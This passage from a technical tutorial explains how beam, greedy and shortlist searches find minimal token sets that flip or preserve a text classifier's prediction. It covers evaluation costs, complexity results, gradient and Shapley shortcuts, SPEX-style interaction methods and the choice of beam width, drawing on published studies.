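Carter and colleagues use a greedy search that works backwards from the full text. They count a set of tokens as sufficient if its score reaches a threshold $\tau$, which they set to 0.85 for positive predictions about the aroma of beers. The search removes every token, continuing after the score first falls below $\tau$ because the score sometimes recovers after further removals. It then restores the tokens in reverse order until the score reaches $\tau$. This gives the smallest sufficient set on the path the search took.

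Feng and colleagues discard any text that loses the predicted class, so their search can't pass through one to reach a shorter text that regains it. TextAttack similarly gives every text that loses the class a score of zero for this task. Even with this rule, Feng and colleagues used a beam of five to cut the second sentence in pairs from SNLI to an average of 1.5 words, and questions from the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD to an average of 2.3 words.

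The four-token example shows that a wider beam can help in this direction too. Removing $a$, $b$ and $d$ leaves a score of 0.66, so $c$ is a sufficient set on its own. A greedy search that starts from the full text first removes $d$, which lowers the score least, and then $c$, because removing $cd$ leaves 0.88. After that, it can't return $\{c\}$. A beam of two keeps both $cd$ and $bd$ as sets to remove. It then adds $a$ to $bd$ and finds that $c$ alone keeps the class.

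### When the search finds a set

Suppose a text has a flip set $S$ of $k$ tokens. The search tests $S$ only if the beam at size $k-1$ contains $S$ without one of its tokens. That smaller set can be in the beam only if the beam before it contained the same set without one more token, and so on down to a single token. The search therefore reaches $S$ exactly when its tokens can be put in some order $t_1, \dots, t_k$ such that every partial set

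$$\{t_1\},\ \{t_1, t_2\},\ \dots,\ \{t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}\}$$

survives in the beam. This assumes that $k$ is no larger than $K$ and that the search hasn't already stopped at a smaller flip set. One such order is enough. A set of three tokens has six possible orders, and five of them may fail.

For a pair, this means that at least one member must rank among the $B$ best single tokens. In the example, the search needs a width of two to find $bc$ because $b$ ranks second, and it would need a width of three to find $cd$.

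Redundant words often fail this condition. Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "Slow at first, but superb acting and a great ending" a probability of 0.97 for "positive". Either "superb" or "great" is enough to keep the review positive, so removing one leaves 0.96, but removing both leaves 0.35. Removing "but" leaves 0.90, removing "ending" leaves 0.92, and removing any other word changes nothing. A beam of two keeps "but" and "ending". Every pair it tests contains one of these words, so it never tests {superb, great}, the only two-word flip set.

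The search may still find a larger set. Suppose the best two pairs are {but, ending} at 0.86 and {but, superb} at 0.88. The third step then tests {but, superb, great}, which flips the class, and the search returns all three words. The set includes "but" only because pairing it with "superb" put "superb" in the beam. With three redundant words, removing even two has almost no effect, so the scores can't guide the search until it removes the third.

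It is hard to say how often this happens in text classifiers, because checking requires the true minimum. The best recent measurement comes from a related problem, finding logical formulas, such as "cat or car, and white", that describe where a neuron in an image model is active. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) built an algorithm that always finds the best formula and compared it with beam search using a beam of five. Where the concepts overlapped, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of neurons in a ResNet model, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. They attribute the failures to beam search's inability to undo earlier decisions.

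The scores were nevertheless close. In the ResNet model, where the two methods disagreed, the formulas from beam search had an average overlap of 0.073 with the neuron's activity, compared with 0.077 for the optimal ones. A gap that small matters little when describing a neuron, but it can matter for a flip set, because a set that lowers the probability to 0.52 has a nearly optimal score and still doesn't flip the class.

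One way to avoid the condition is to drop the beam. Goethals and colleagues score each word alone, then test pairs, then larger sets, starting at each size with the sets whose words had the most effect individually. In the four-token example, they would test the pairs in the order $ab$, $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and reach $bc$ at the ninth evaluation, one sooner than the beam of two. Their method would also reach {superb, great} eventually, because it doesn't rule out pairs of individually weak words. In a long text, however, such a pair comes near the end of a long list, and they stopped each search after 60 seconds.

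*BeamAttack* (2023), a method for fooling classifiers by substituting words, also uses a beam, but ranks the texts from the previous step together with the new ones. A good text then stays in the beam when all its extensions are worse. This doesn't help find a pair of redundant words, since neither word gets into the beam.

### Mistakes that change the result

Without merging, the beam can fill up with duplicates. The search can reach a set of $k$ tokens from as many as $k$ smaller sets, with the same score each time. Suppose that removing $bc$ in the example left 0.71 instead of 0.40. The best two pairs would be $ab$ at 0.70 and $bc$ at 0.71. A search that doesn't merge duplicates reaches $ab$ from both $a$ and $b$, and fills both places in the beam with it. It then never tests $bcd$, because it extends only one distinct pair, as a greedy search would.

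TextAttack's beam search puts all the new texts in one list and keeps the best without merging duplicates. According to TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*, the library caches the model's results by default. This avoids repeated evaluations, but duplicates can still take up places in the beam. A program that merges duplicates should compare token positions rather than words, because the same word can appear twice in a text and matter in only one place.

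The search should leave special tokens unchanged. BERT's tokenizer adds a marker at the start of the text and another at the end of each segment, and the classifier usually reads its decision from the start marker. A search that can perturb the start marker may find that changing it flips the prediction for almost every text, which doesn't show which words matter. In AllenNLP, another software library, *hotflip* has a default list of tokens to ignore, which includes these markers, the mask token and five common punctuation marks.

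Protecting tokens other than the markers limits what the search can find. An exclamation mark may well affect a sentiment classifier, but a search that protects punctuation would miss this. TextAttack's recipe for shortening texts also protects stopwords, which are very common words. Standard stopword lists often include "not", so a search that protects every word on such a list can't find the flip set {not} in "The film is not bad".

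Tokenizers also split words into pieces. If "unpredictable" becomes "un" and "predictable", deleting the first piece turns praise for a thriller into a complaint. The search would then report "un" as a flip set of size one, although the flip comes from "predictable", a word that wasn't in the review. Perturbing all the pieces of a word together avoids this. Set sizes then count words instead of pieces, and sizes are comparable only between searches that use the same unit. In one case study, Goethals and colleagues perturbed whole sentences and found sets averaging just over two sentences, which could easily contain dozens of words.

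Ties matter when they occur at the last place in the beam. In the review above, "superb" and "great" both leave 0.96. A beam of three has room for only one, though either would do in this case. With larger sets, the choice can affect whether the search succeeds. Ties are common when an interface rounds probabilities to two decimals. TextAttack's code has no explicit rule for ties, so the result depends on the sorting routine. Wang and colleagues break ties in favor of the set whose values are more probable in the data. For text, a simple fixed rule, such as taking the earlier token first, at least makes the result repeatable. Keeping every set that ties for the last place is safer but requires more evaluations.

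The most damaging mistake is to let the target class change during the search. This happens if the program uses the highest probability in each new output instead of the probability of $\hat{y}$. In the example, removing $bc$ gives the original class 0.40 and the other class 0.60. The program uses 0.60, which is above 0.5, so it continues searching. With two classes, the highest probability can never be below 0.5, so this program never finds a flip.

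Using the dataset's correct label instead of the predicted class causes a similar error. If the classifier got the original text wrong, its prediction already differs from the correct label, so the search stops before removing anything. Feng and colleagues avoided this by using only the predicted class. The error matters most in debugging, where the misclassified texts are the ones that need explaining.

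## How many model evaluations the search needs, and how to need fewer

In a text of 500 tokens, a beam search of width five takes about 5,500 model evaluations to look for a flip set of up to three tokens. Exhaustive search takes almost 21 million. Both figures come from counting the sets each search tests.

### Counting the sets

A text of $n$ tokens has $\binom{n}{i}$ sets of size $i$, so the number of sets that exhaustive search tests up to size $k$ is

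$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\binom{n}{i}$$

For a small fixed $k$, the last term dominates and grows roughly as $n^k/k!$. Doubling the length of a text therefore gives about eight times as many sets of three tokens.

Beam search first tests $n$ single tokens. To reach size $i$, it extends each of the $B$ kept sets by each of the $n-i+1$ tokens not yet in it. Adding up the steps gives at most

$$n + B\sum_{i=2}^{k}(n-i+1) = n + B\left[(k-1)n - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\right]$$

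For greedy search up to size three on the four-token example from the previous section, the formula gives 4 + (8 − 3) = 9 sets. Running the model on the original text brings the total to ten evaluations, which matches the table in that section.

With $k = 3$ and $B = 5$, the two searches compare as follows.

| Tokens in the text | Exhaustive search | Beam search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,350 | 205 | 7 |
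| 100 | 166,750 | 1,085 | 154 |
| 500 | 20,833,750 | 5,485 | 3,798 |

If a classifier gets through 100 texts a second, the last row means 55 seconds for beam search and 58 hours for exhaustive search.

The beam search figures are upper limits. The search stops at the first set size that flips the prediction, so a 500-token text takes only 500 evaluations if changing a single token is enough. Merging duplicate sets also saves a little. Two different sets in the beam share at most one extension, so merging removes at most $B(B-1)/2$ sets per step. With a beam width of five, that is at most ten sets per step, or 20 of the 5,485 evaluations.

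### When the cost grows faster than the text

For a fixed maximum set size $k$, the number of evaluations in beam search grows linearly with $n$. But people often set the maximum as a share of the text. The attack in *HotFlip*, for example, could change up to 10% of a document's characters. If $k$ is a quarter of $n$, a 500-token text allows sets of up to 125 tokens, and a beam of five may need 271,750 evaluations. A 1,000-token text may need 1,090,375, about four times as many. With $k = cn$, the count is close to $B(c - c^2/2)\,n^2$. The search reaches size $k$ only if it finds no smaller flip set, so a large maximum adds the most evaluations on texts where the search fails.

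A search for sufficient sets that starts from the full text needs a number of evaluations quadratic in the text's length, because it has to remove almost every token. The greedy version that Carter and colleagues use tests $n$ tokens, then $n-1$, and so on, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$, or 125,250 evaluations for 500 tokens. A beam of five would need up to 624,250. Restoring tokens to a fully perturbed text takes as many evaluations as a search for flip sets, which is 5,485 for sets of up to three tokens. Carter and colleagues argue that working backwards handles interactions better, but that argument has to be weighed against the much larger number of evaluations.

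If a method substitutes tokens and each token has $m$ possible substitutes, beam search needs $m$ times as many evaluations, because every extension comes in $m$ versions. With ten substitutes per token, 5,485 becomes 54,850. The number of evaluations grows much faster for exhaustive search, because a set of $i$ tokens has $m^i$ versions. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), a study of memorised text, gives an example in which a passage of 50 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, has more than $10^{12}$ versions that differ from it in at most two places. A beam of five would still need about 9.4 million evaluations, which is why substitution methods use short lists of candidates. Averaging over ten fill-ins, or running a randomised model ten times per text, also multiplies the count by ten.

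Each evaluation also takes longer on a longer text. The network processes every token, and its attention layers compare every token with the others, so the computation grows at least in proportion to $n$ and, for very long texts, closer to $n^2$. With a fixed $k$, going from 100 to 500 tokens requires five times as many evaluations, and each one takes at least five times as much computation, so the total is at least 25 times as large. If $k$ grows with the text, the factor is about 125.

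### What is proved about the difficulty

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) bears on whether a better algorithm could find a minimum set with much less testing. It classifies the difficulty of such problems for several kinds of model. The inputs are lists of zeros and ones, which fits a text where each token is either present or perturbed in one fixed way. The neural networks it covers are multilayer perceptrons, a simple standard type.

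| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs flip the class? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ inputs? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is this particular set sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those where a "no" answer has one. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class. $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question in one step. Theorists believe it is larger than NP.

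Minimum flip sets are easy to find for linear models because one can rank the inputs by their contributions and take the top $k$, as in Martens and Provost's proof. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues start from a known hard problem, finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge in a graph. One can build a network whose inputs stand for the nodes and whose class flips only when the changed nodes touch every edge. A fast method for finding minimum flip sets would therefore also solve the graph problem quickly.

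The sufficient sets in the table must keep the class the same for all values of the other inputs, so even checking one is hard. If a single rule replaces the other tokens instead, one evaluation checks a set. Finding the smallest such set then means finding the fewest tokens to restore to a fully perturbed text to change its class to $\hat{y}$. This is also a minimum-change problem, so it is no harder than finding a flip set.

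Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that these results describe the worst case. A trained sentiment classifier may be much easier to search than a network built to encode a hard graph.

An example shows, without complexity theory, that a search that sees only the classifier's outputs may have to try every set of a given size. Suppose a classifier flips only when exactly three particular tokens of a 100-token text are missing, and returns the same probability for every other version. Until the search removes those three, the outputs don't show which tokens matter, so it may have to try all 161,700 sets of three. Beam search works in practice to the extent that the probability starts to fall before the class flips.

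The classes in the table are proven, but the hard problems have no polynomial-time method only if P differs from NP, which is still an open question. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cv}$ for some fixed $c > 0$, where $v$ is the number of variables. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). These results don't affect the table, because NP-completeness never depended on the hypothesis.

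More precise claims about how long the search must take relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which has been refuted. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding $k$ nodes in a graph that all connect to one another. Trying every set of $k$ nodes takes time $n^{O(k)}$, and the argument that this is essentially optimal assumed the hypothesis. Exhaustive search for flip sets has the same form, so an argument based on the hypothesis can no longer show that it is close to optimal. It could still be close to optimal because, as Fortnow points out, the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its implications false.

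Some search problems are manageable whenever $k$ is small. For example, finding $k$ nodes that touch every edge of a graph takes time proportional to $2^k$ times the size of the graph, so a small $k$ is manageable even when the graph is huge. Barceló and colleagues give evidence that the difficulty of finding flip sets in deep networks does not come only from $k$. For networks with $3t+3$ layers and weights of limited precision, they prove the problem is hard for level $t$ of a hierarchy of classes that theorists believe get strictly harder. If that belief is right, networks of 36 layers are harder to search than networks of six.

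The new 3-SAT algorithm will not speed up any of this. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm is itself an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. In a later post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. The algorithm also gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Finding flip sets would probably have the same problem, since the formula would have to describe the whole network as well as the $n$ tokens.

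### Batching and reusing earlier computation

Batching can greatly reduce the waiting time without changing the result or the number of evaluations. Within one step of beam search, no candidate depends on another, so a graphics processor can evaluate them in batches. The third step on a 500-token text tests up to 2,490 sets, which fit into 39 batches of 64. Only the $k$ steps have to run in order.

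The search can reduce computation further when the model reads from left to right, because the model's representation of a token then depends only on that token and the ones before it. Perturbing token 300, for example, leaves the computation for the first 299 unchanged. A program can store the intermediate results for each set in the beam and recompute only from the newly perturbed token onwards. If that token is equally likely to be at any position, this halves the computation on average, but it requires memory for $B$ sets of stored results.

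The saving is much larger when a long instruction precedes the text. With 900 tokens of instructions and a text of 100 tokens, the average evaluation recomputes about 50 of the 1,000 tokens. Cooper and colleagues, who use beam search to find likely continuations of a prompt, also process the prompt only once. If the instructions come after the text, the model has to process them again in every evaluation. Moving them to the front could change the classifier's decision, so the search should keep the order in which the classifier is normally used.

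None of this works for BERT and similar models, where every token's representation also depends on the tokens after it.

### Estimating effects from gradients

A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the output changes as each embedding moves. One ordinary run of the network, the forward pass, followed by one backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens at once. If the replacement rule is a mask token with embedding $e_{\text{mask}}$, the estimated probability after also masking token $i$, whose embedding is $e_i$, is

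$$f(x_{-S})_{\hat{y}} + (e_{\text{mask}} - e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i} f(x_{-S})_{\hat{y}}$$

The search can thus rank every extension of a set $S$ after a forward and a backward pass on $x_{-S}$ alone. *HotFlip* applies the idea to swapping characters. With a beam of $b$, up to $r$ changes, $L$ characters and an alphabet $V$, it needs $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Running the classifier on every candidate would take $O(brL|V|)$ evaluations. (The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors.)

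For the 500-token example, the search makes 16 forward passes, one on the original text and five at each of the three sizes. It also makes 11 backward passes, because it doesn't have to extend the final sets. These passes replace 5,485 evaluations. But the search tests only 15 sets for a flip, so it misses any flip set that the estimates rank sixth or lower.

The estimates can be badly wrong because masking a token moves its embedding a long way, while a gradient describes only very small moves. Gradient estimates are also too low for redundant words, as leave-one-out scores are. Deleting a token shifts every later token by one position, which makes the effect harder to estimate. *HotFlip* treats the deletion of a character as a series of swaps and adds up the estimates through the end of the word. For a deleted token, the sum would run to the end of the text. Estimates therefore suit masking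 better than deletion, and they require access to the model's weights.

A safer design uses gradients to choose candidates and the classifier to score them. If the search runs the classifier on the 20 extensions of each set that the gradient ranks highest, it needs 20 + 100 + 100 = 220 evaluations up to size three, plus the 11 backward passes, however many tokens the text has. The classifier's scores can correct the gradient's estimates for those 20 candidates, but the search can still miss a token that the gradient ranks too low.

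### Searching only a shortlist

It is also possible to rank the tokens once and search only among the best $r$. With leave-one-out scores, the ranking costs $n$ evaluations and doubles as the first step of the search. The total is then

$$n + B\left[(k-1)r - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\right]$$

For 500 tokens, a shortlist of 50, $k = 3$ and $B = 5$, this comes to 985 evaluations. With a shortlist of 20, no beam is needed. Testing all 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three brings the total to 1,830, a third of what the full beam search needs. It also finds every flip set of two or three tokens within the shortlist, including any that a beam search could miss because their partial sets score poorly.

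Searching only a shortlist, however, can miss every set that includes a token outside it. Redundant words are again likely to be left out, and a wide beam doesn't help with that. Ranking the tokens using texts with several tokens missing at once, as in LIME, makes better use of the evaluations.

### Ranking tokens by their effect in random combinations

*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) combines a shortlist with such a ranking. Its method, CLOSS, looks for a few substitutions that flip the class. It first uses a language model and gradients to propose $K = 30$ substitutes for each token. It then ranks the positions by a gradient score and keeps the top 15%, which is also the largest share of the text it may change.

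Next, CLOSS estimates a Shapley value for each remaining substitution. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is their average contribution to the teams they could join. Here the players are substitutions, and the teams are random combinations of them, each covering half the shortlisted positions. CLOSS runs the classifier on each combination and records how far the output moves towards the other class. It estimates a substitution's value as the average movement over the combinations that include it minus the average over those that don't.

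The number of evaluations for this stage doesn't depend on the text's length. With $p$ positions on the shortlist there are $pK$ substitutions, and each combination tests $p/2$ of them at once. To test each substitution $w$ times on average therefore takes

$$\frac{w \cdot pK}{p/2} = 2wK$$

combinations. With the default $w = 5$, that is 300.

The beam search then extends each of the 15 kept sets with only the 15 highest-valued substitutions that fit it, so each step needs at most 225 evaluations. For a 100-token text with 15 shortlisted positions, trying every substitute would take about 6,300 evaluations in the second step.

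The Shapley value handles redundancy better than the leave-one-out score. In the review from the previous section, removing "superb" or "great" alone lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.96, but removing both lowers it to 0.35. About half the random combinations that remove "superb" also remove "great", so its value reflects the larger drop. Leaving the other words aside, "superb" gets a value of about 0.31, while "but", which leads under the leave-one-out score, gets 0.07. A beam guided by these values would start with "superb" and "great".

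That only helps if both words get past the gradient filter, which is computed on the original text and can easily underrate them. The other risk is sampling error. If five combinations include "superb", there is about a 3% chance that none of them includes "great", and "superb" would then appear to have no effect. A search that only removes tokens has one option per position, so the formula gives just ten combinations for $w = 5$. Such a search can use a much larger $w$. With $w = 100$, the ranking takes 200 evaluations.

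Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on 1,000 film reviews averaging 57 words. With a RoBERTa classifier, it failed to flip the prediction for 4.2% of the reviews and changed an average of 3.1% of the tokens in the rest. A version of HotFlip they tuned for the task failed on 7.1% and changed 5.1% of the tokens, and HotFlip with its original settings failed on 37.0%. With BERT, CLOSS failed on 4.1% and the tuned HotFlip on 4.5%. On a dataset of questions and possible answers, the tuned HotFlip failed slightly less often than CLOSS. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because CLOSS also chooses its substitutes differently. Separate tests, however, showed that the Shapley values improved both the success rate and the quality of the edits.

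### Searching phrases before words

A long text can also be searched in two rounds, first by phrase and then by word. Suppose a 500-token text divides into 50 phrases of ten tokens. A beam of five needs at most 535 evaluations to test sets of up to three phrases. If it finds a flip set of three phrases, a second search over their 30 tokens needs at most 315. The two rounds therefore need at most 850 evaluations, compared with 5,485 for a single search over all 500 tokens. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, mention two methods for language models that similarly score paragraphs first, then sentences or words.

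The first round can overlook a phrase whose words have opposite effects on the prediction. In "The film is not bad", removing "not" flips the class, but removing the phrase "not bad" leaves "The film is", which the classifier may still label positive. The phrase then looks unimportant, even though "not" is a flip set by itself.

The result may also be larger than necessary. If one phrase contains six mildly positive words that together decide the class, the first round stops at that phrase. The second round searches only inside it, so it can't find a flip set of two words from two other phrases. Splitting the text at natural boundaries keeps a negation with the word it negates and makes the phrases easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove either problem.

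### Recovering interactions from random masks

SPEX itself estimates the effects of all combinations of tokens from one collection of masked texts. It writes the classifier's output with a set $S$ of tokens masked as a sum over all sets $T$ of tokens:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

The number $F(T)$ is the strength of the interaction among the tokens in $T$. There are $2^n$ such numbers, but Kang and colleagues find that almost all are close to zero and that the large ones usually involve fewer than five tokens. They choose the masks with an error-correcting code, the kind used to reconstruct garbled messages. They can then identify the large interactions from the pattern of outputs, without testing each one separately.

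The method takes about $C\,2^b\,t\log_2 n$ evaluations for a text of $n$ tokens, where $t$ is roughly the size of the largest interaction it can recover. The experiments used $C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$. With these values, the formula gives about 25,500 evaluations for 100 tokens and 38,300 for 1,000, so a text ten times as long needs only about 50% more evaluations. Listing every interaction of up to five tokens would be infeasible at either length.

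The interactions can involve words that are far apart. Kang and colleagues gave the 2024 language model GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that a combination of four words, both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

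*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports matching the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many evaluations. The method masks tokens at random, runs the classifier on the masked texts, and fits a set of decision trees that predicts the classifier's output from the mask. It then extracts the interactions from the trees, which requires no further evaluations. The experiments used $\alpha\, n\log_2 n$ masked texts for an input of $n$ tokens, with $\alpha$ from 2 to 8. That is about 1,300 to 5,300 evaluations for 100 tokens and 9,000 to 35,900 for 500.

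Beam search therefore needs fewer evaluations for very small sets. With 500 tokens and a width of five, it needs at most 7,970 evaluations to reach size four and 10,450 to reach size five, so even with its smallest budget, ProxySPEX needs fewer only from size five upwards. But ProxySPEX can use the same collection of masked texts for every set size. Butler and colleagues use the fitted interactions to compute which $r$ tokens to mask for the greatest effect, which takes negligible time compared with running the model. To look for a flip set, a user could do this for $r = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and run the classifier once with each resulting set masked.

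ProxySPEX relies on large interactions containing smaller subsets that also have large interactions. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 texts and images, and found that for the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the subsets with one token fewer were also among the strongest. This does not guarantee that beam search will work, because beam search needs partial sets to show an effect when they are removed from the full text. If either "superb" or "great" keeps a review positive, each word has a large $F$ of its own, because in many randomly masked texts the other word is missing. But removing just one of them from the full review has almost no effect, so a beam search that starts there drops that word.

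SPEX can fail when the output depends on many interactions at once, and ProxySPEX did badly in simulations where strong interactions had no strong subsets. Both methods also learn from texts that are much less complete than the ones that matter for flip sets. Random masking removes about half the tokens, so nearly every masked version of a 500-word review lacks between 220 and 280 words, while removing a flip set of three words leaves 497 in place. A fitted model can be accurate on average over the masked texts and still be wrong about the nearly complete ones. The classifier itself may also behave oddly on texts with half their words missing.

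In Butler and colleagues' tests on reviews of 256 to 512 words and on three other datasets, the tokens that ProxySPEX selected changed the real model's output over 20% more than those a linear model selected. This suggests that the fitted interactions hold for the real model to some extent. But the classifier must still be run to confirm a predicted flip set, and if the predictions fail at every size, the text may still have a small flip set that the fitted model failed to predict.

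## Choosing the beam width

Doubling the beam width roughly doubles the computation a search needs, and in most published tests, widening the beam beyond about ten improved the results little. But classifiers trained on one collection of news stories needed a width of 1,000, although the stories were short. The safest way to choose a width is therefore to try several on a sample of the texts.

### Widths from 1 to 100 on short sentences

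Zhou and Shah measured the effect of width on their RoBERTa sentiment classifier, with sentences of 19 words on average. They search for an order of all the words, from most to least important, rather than a single set. Each time the search adds a word to the order, it runs the classifier on the sentence without the words chosen so far, and again on those words alone. An order's score is its comprehensiveness minus its sufficiency, so higher is better. The search continues until every word has a place, even if the class flips earlier.

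| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| Width 5 | 0.731 | 0.020 | 0.711 | 0.77 |
| Width 10 | 0.734 | 0.020 | 0.714 | 1.15 |
| Width 20 | 0.736 | 0.020 | 0.716 | 1.72 |
| Width 50 | 0.739 | 0.020 | 0.719 | 2.85 |
| Width 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 4.37 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 4.75 |

Increasing the beam width from 1 to 10 gained 0.017, and increasing it from 10 to 100 gained another 0.006. Even greedy search, which has a beam width of 1, beat LIME and took less than a tenth of the time.

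Scoring the words again after each choice mattered far more than width. Ranking the words once by leave-one-out score gave a difference of 0.469, which is 0.228 below greedy search. The whole gain from widening the beam to 100 was 0.023. (Part of the larger gap arises because the leave-one-out score takes no account of sufficiency.)

For a sentence of 19 words, a beam of 100 scores about 82 times as many partial orders as greedy search but took only 11.5 times as long, probably because of batching. On long texts, the time should grow more nearly in proportion to the beam width, because even greedy search fills the graphics card.

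These widths don't carry over directly to a search for flip sets. The orders "great, superb" and "superb, great" take up two places in the beam, although the search can extend both in the same ways. Three words have six orders, so a beam of ten may hold only a few distinct sets. A search that merges duplicates may therefore do as well with a smaller width. But the scores in the table are averages over whole sentences and over many sentences, so a rise of 0.003 could come from a small improvement in every sentence or from much smaller flip sets in a few. The wider beam is worth using for someone who needs to explain one of those few.

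It would also help to know how close a width of 100 comes to the best possible score. That score can be computed for a 19-word sentence, because the classifier's output depends only on which words are missing, and there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, ways to choose them. A program could run the classifier once on each of these texts, then build the best order one word at a time, storing only the best order for each set of missing words. Zhou and Shah considered exhaustive search impossible at this length because 19 words have about $10^{17}$ orders, but this method doesn't try every order. At 100 texts a second, the classifier runs would take about an hour and a half per sentence, which is practical for checking a few dozen sentences.

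### Why some classifiers need a much wider beam

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on when a small width fails. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in probability as tokens are removed in a given order. Its highest and lowest possible values differ between classifiers. On the same short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. To find the limits for each text, Edin and colleagues ran a beam search like Zhou and Shah's over removal orders, once for the highest value and once for the lowest.

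They chose the width by starting at 1 and doubling it until two doublings in a row changed neither limit by more than a set threshold. A width of five was enough on four of their five datasets: Yelp reviews, two sets of film reviews, and the sentence pairs of SNLI. On the fifth, a set of news stories called AG-News, the limits settled only at a width of 1,000.

Length can't explain this, because the median AG-News text had 37 words, compared with 52 for the Yelp reviews and 132 for the longer film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the AG-News classifiers respond to groups of words that have to be removed together before the prediction changes, though they did not test this. It would make sense for news topics, since a football report may contain a dozen words that each point to "sport".

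A width of 1,000 makes the search slow. With a width of five, finding both limits took about a minute for a text of 100 words on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. The number of evaluations grows with the width and with the square of the length, so a 37-word story at a width of 1,000 needs about 27 times as many as the 100-word text at a width of five, and would take almost half an hour at the same speed.

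Edin and colleagues also checked the beam against exhaustive search on texts of up to 12 words. A beam width of five gave almost exactly the same rankings of classifiers and explanation methods as exhaustive search. This was an easy test because half the short Yelp reviews had five words or fewer, so a beam of five kept all their words after the first step. All twelve classifiers were small models from 2018 and 2019, and a large language model might need a different width on the same texts.

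### Evidence from word substitution

Research on fooling classifiers offers larger comparisons of how many classifier evaluations different searches need. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) replaced words with near-synonyms until the classifier made a mistake. They kept the allowed substitutes fixed while they changed the search, which earlier papers had often failed to do. One of the searches ranks the words once, by how much the output changes when each is replaced with an unknown-word token, then substitutes them in that order. The table gives their results for BERT with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. The evaluation counts are averages over successful attacks.

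| Texts | Search | Success (%) | Model evaluations | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Ranking first | 55.3 | 232 | 9.0 |
| Yelp reviews | Greedy | 63.2 | 1,480 | 4.8 |
| Yelp reviews | Beam of eight | 67.3 | 9,674 | 4.5 |
| Film-review sentences | Ranking first | 55.6 | 40 | 14.1 |
| Film-review sentences | Greedy | 59.4 | 69 | 10.3 |
| Film-review sentences | Beam of eight | 65.8 | 303 | 10.1 |
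| SNLI pairs | Ranking first | 47.3 | 30 | 8.0 |
| SNLI pairs | Greedy | 49.6 | 19 | 6.5 |
| SNLI pairs | Beam of eight | 52.6 | 49 | 6.5 |

On the Yelp reviews, which are much longer than the other texts, a beam of eight needed 6.5 times as many evaluations as greedy search and 42 times as many as ranking first. Ranking first saves more on longer texts because its number of evaluations grows only in proportion to the length. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranking first for those longer than a few sentences or when time is short.

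That advice suits an attacker, who needs any change that works. An explanation needs a small set, and on the Yelp reviews ranking first changed twice as many words as beam search. Greedy search is a better compromise, since it came within 0.3 percentage points of the beam of eight on all three datasets. (The shares cover only texts that every search managed to flip, which are probably the easier ones.)

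The success rates also make the search look more useful than it is. When Yoo and colleagues put the words in random order instead of ranking them, the attack still succeeded on 53.9% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 55.3% with a ranking. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) attributes a similar result to the rules that limit which substitutes are allowed. Under the strictest of Yoo and colleagues' rules, the average word has fewer than one permitted substitute, so the search has very few options to choose from.

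Berger and colleagues then removed the restrictions. On the film-review sentences, greedy search and beams of four and eight all flipped every prediction. Picking substitutes at random and keeping those that helped flipped 98.7%, with an average of 16 evaluations compared with 2,504 for the beam of eight. But the random method changed 37.5% of the words, while greedy search changed 9.2% and the beam of eight 8.9%. Searching barely raised the success rate, but it was well worth doing because it made the changes much smaller, though most of that benefit came from greedy search. It therefore makes sense to compare set sizes when choosing a width for explanations.

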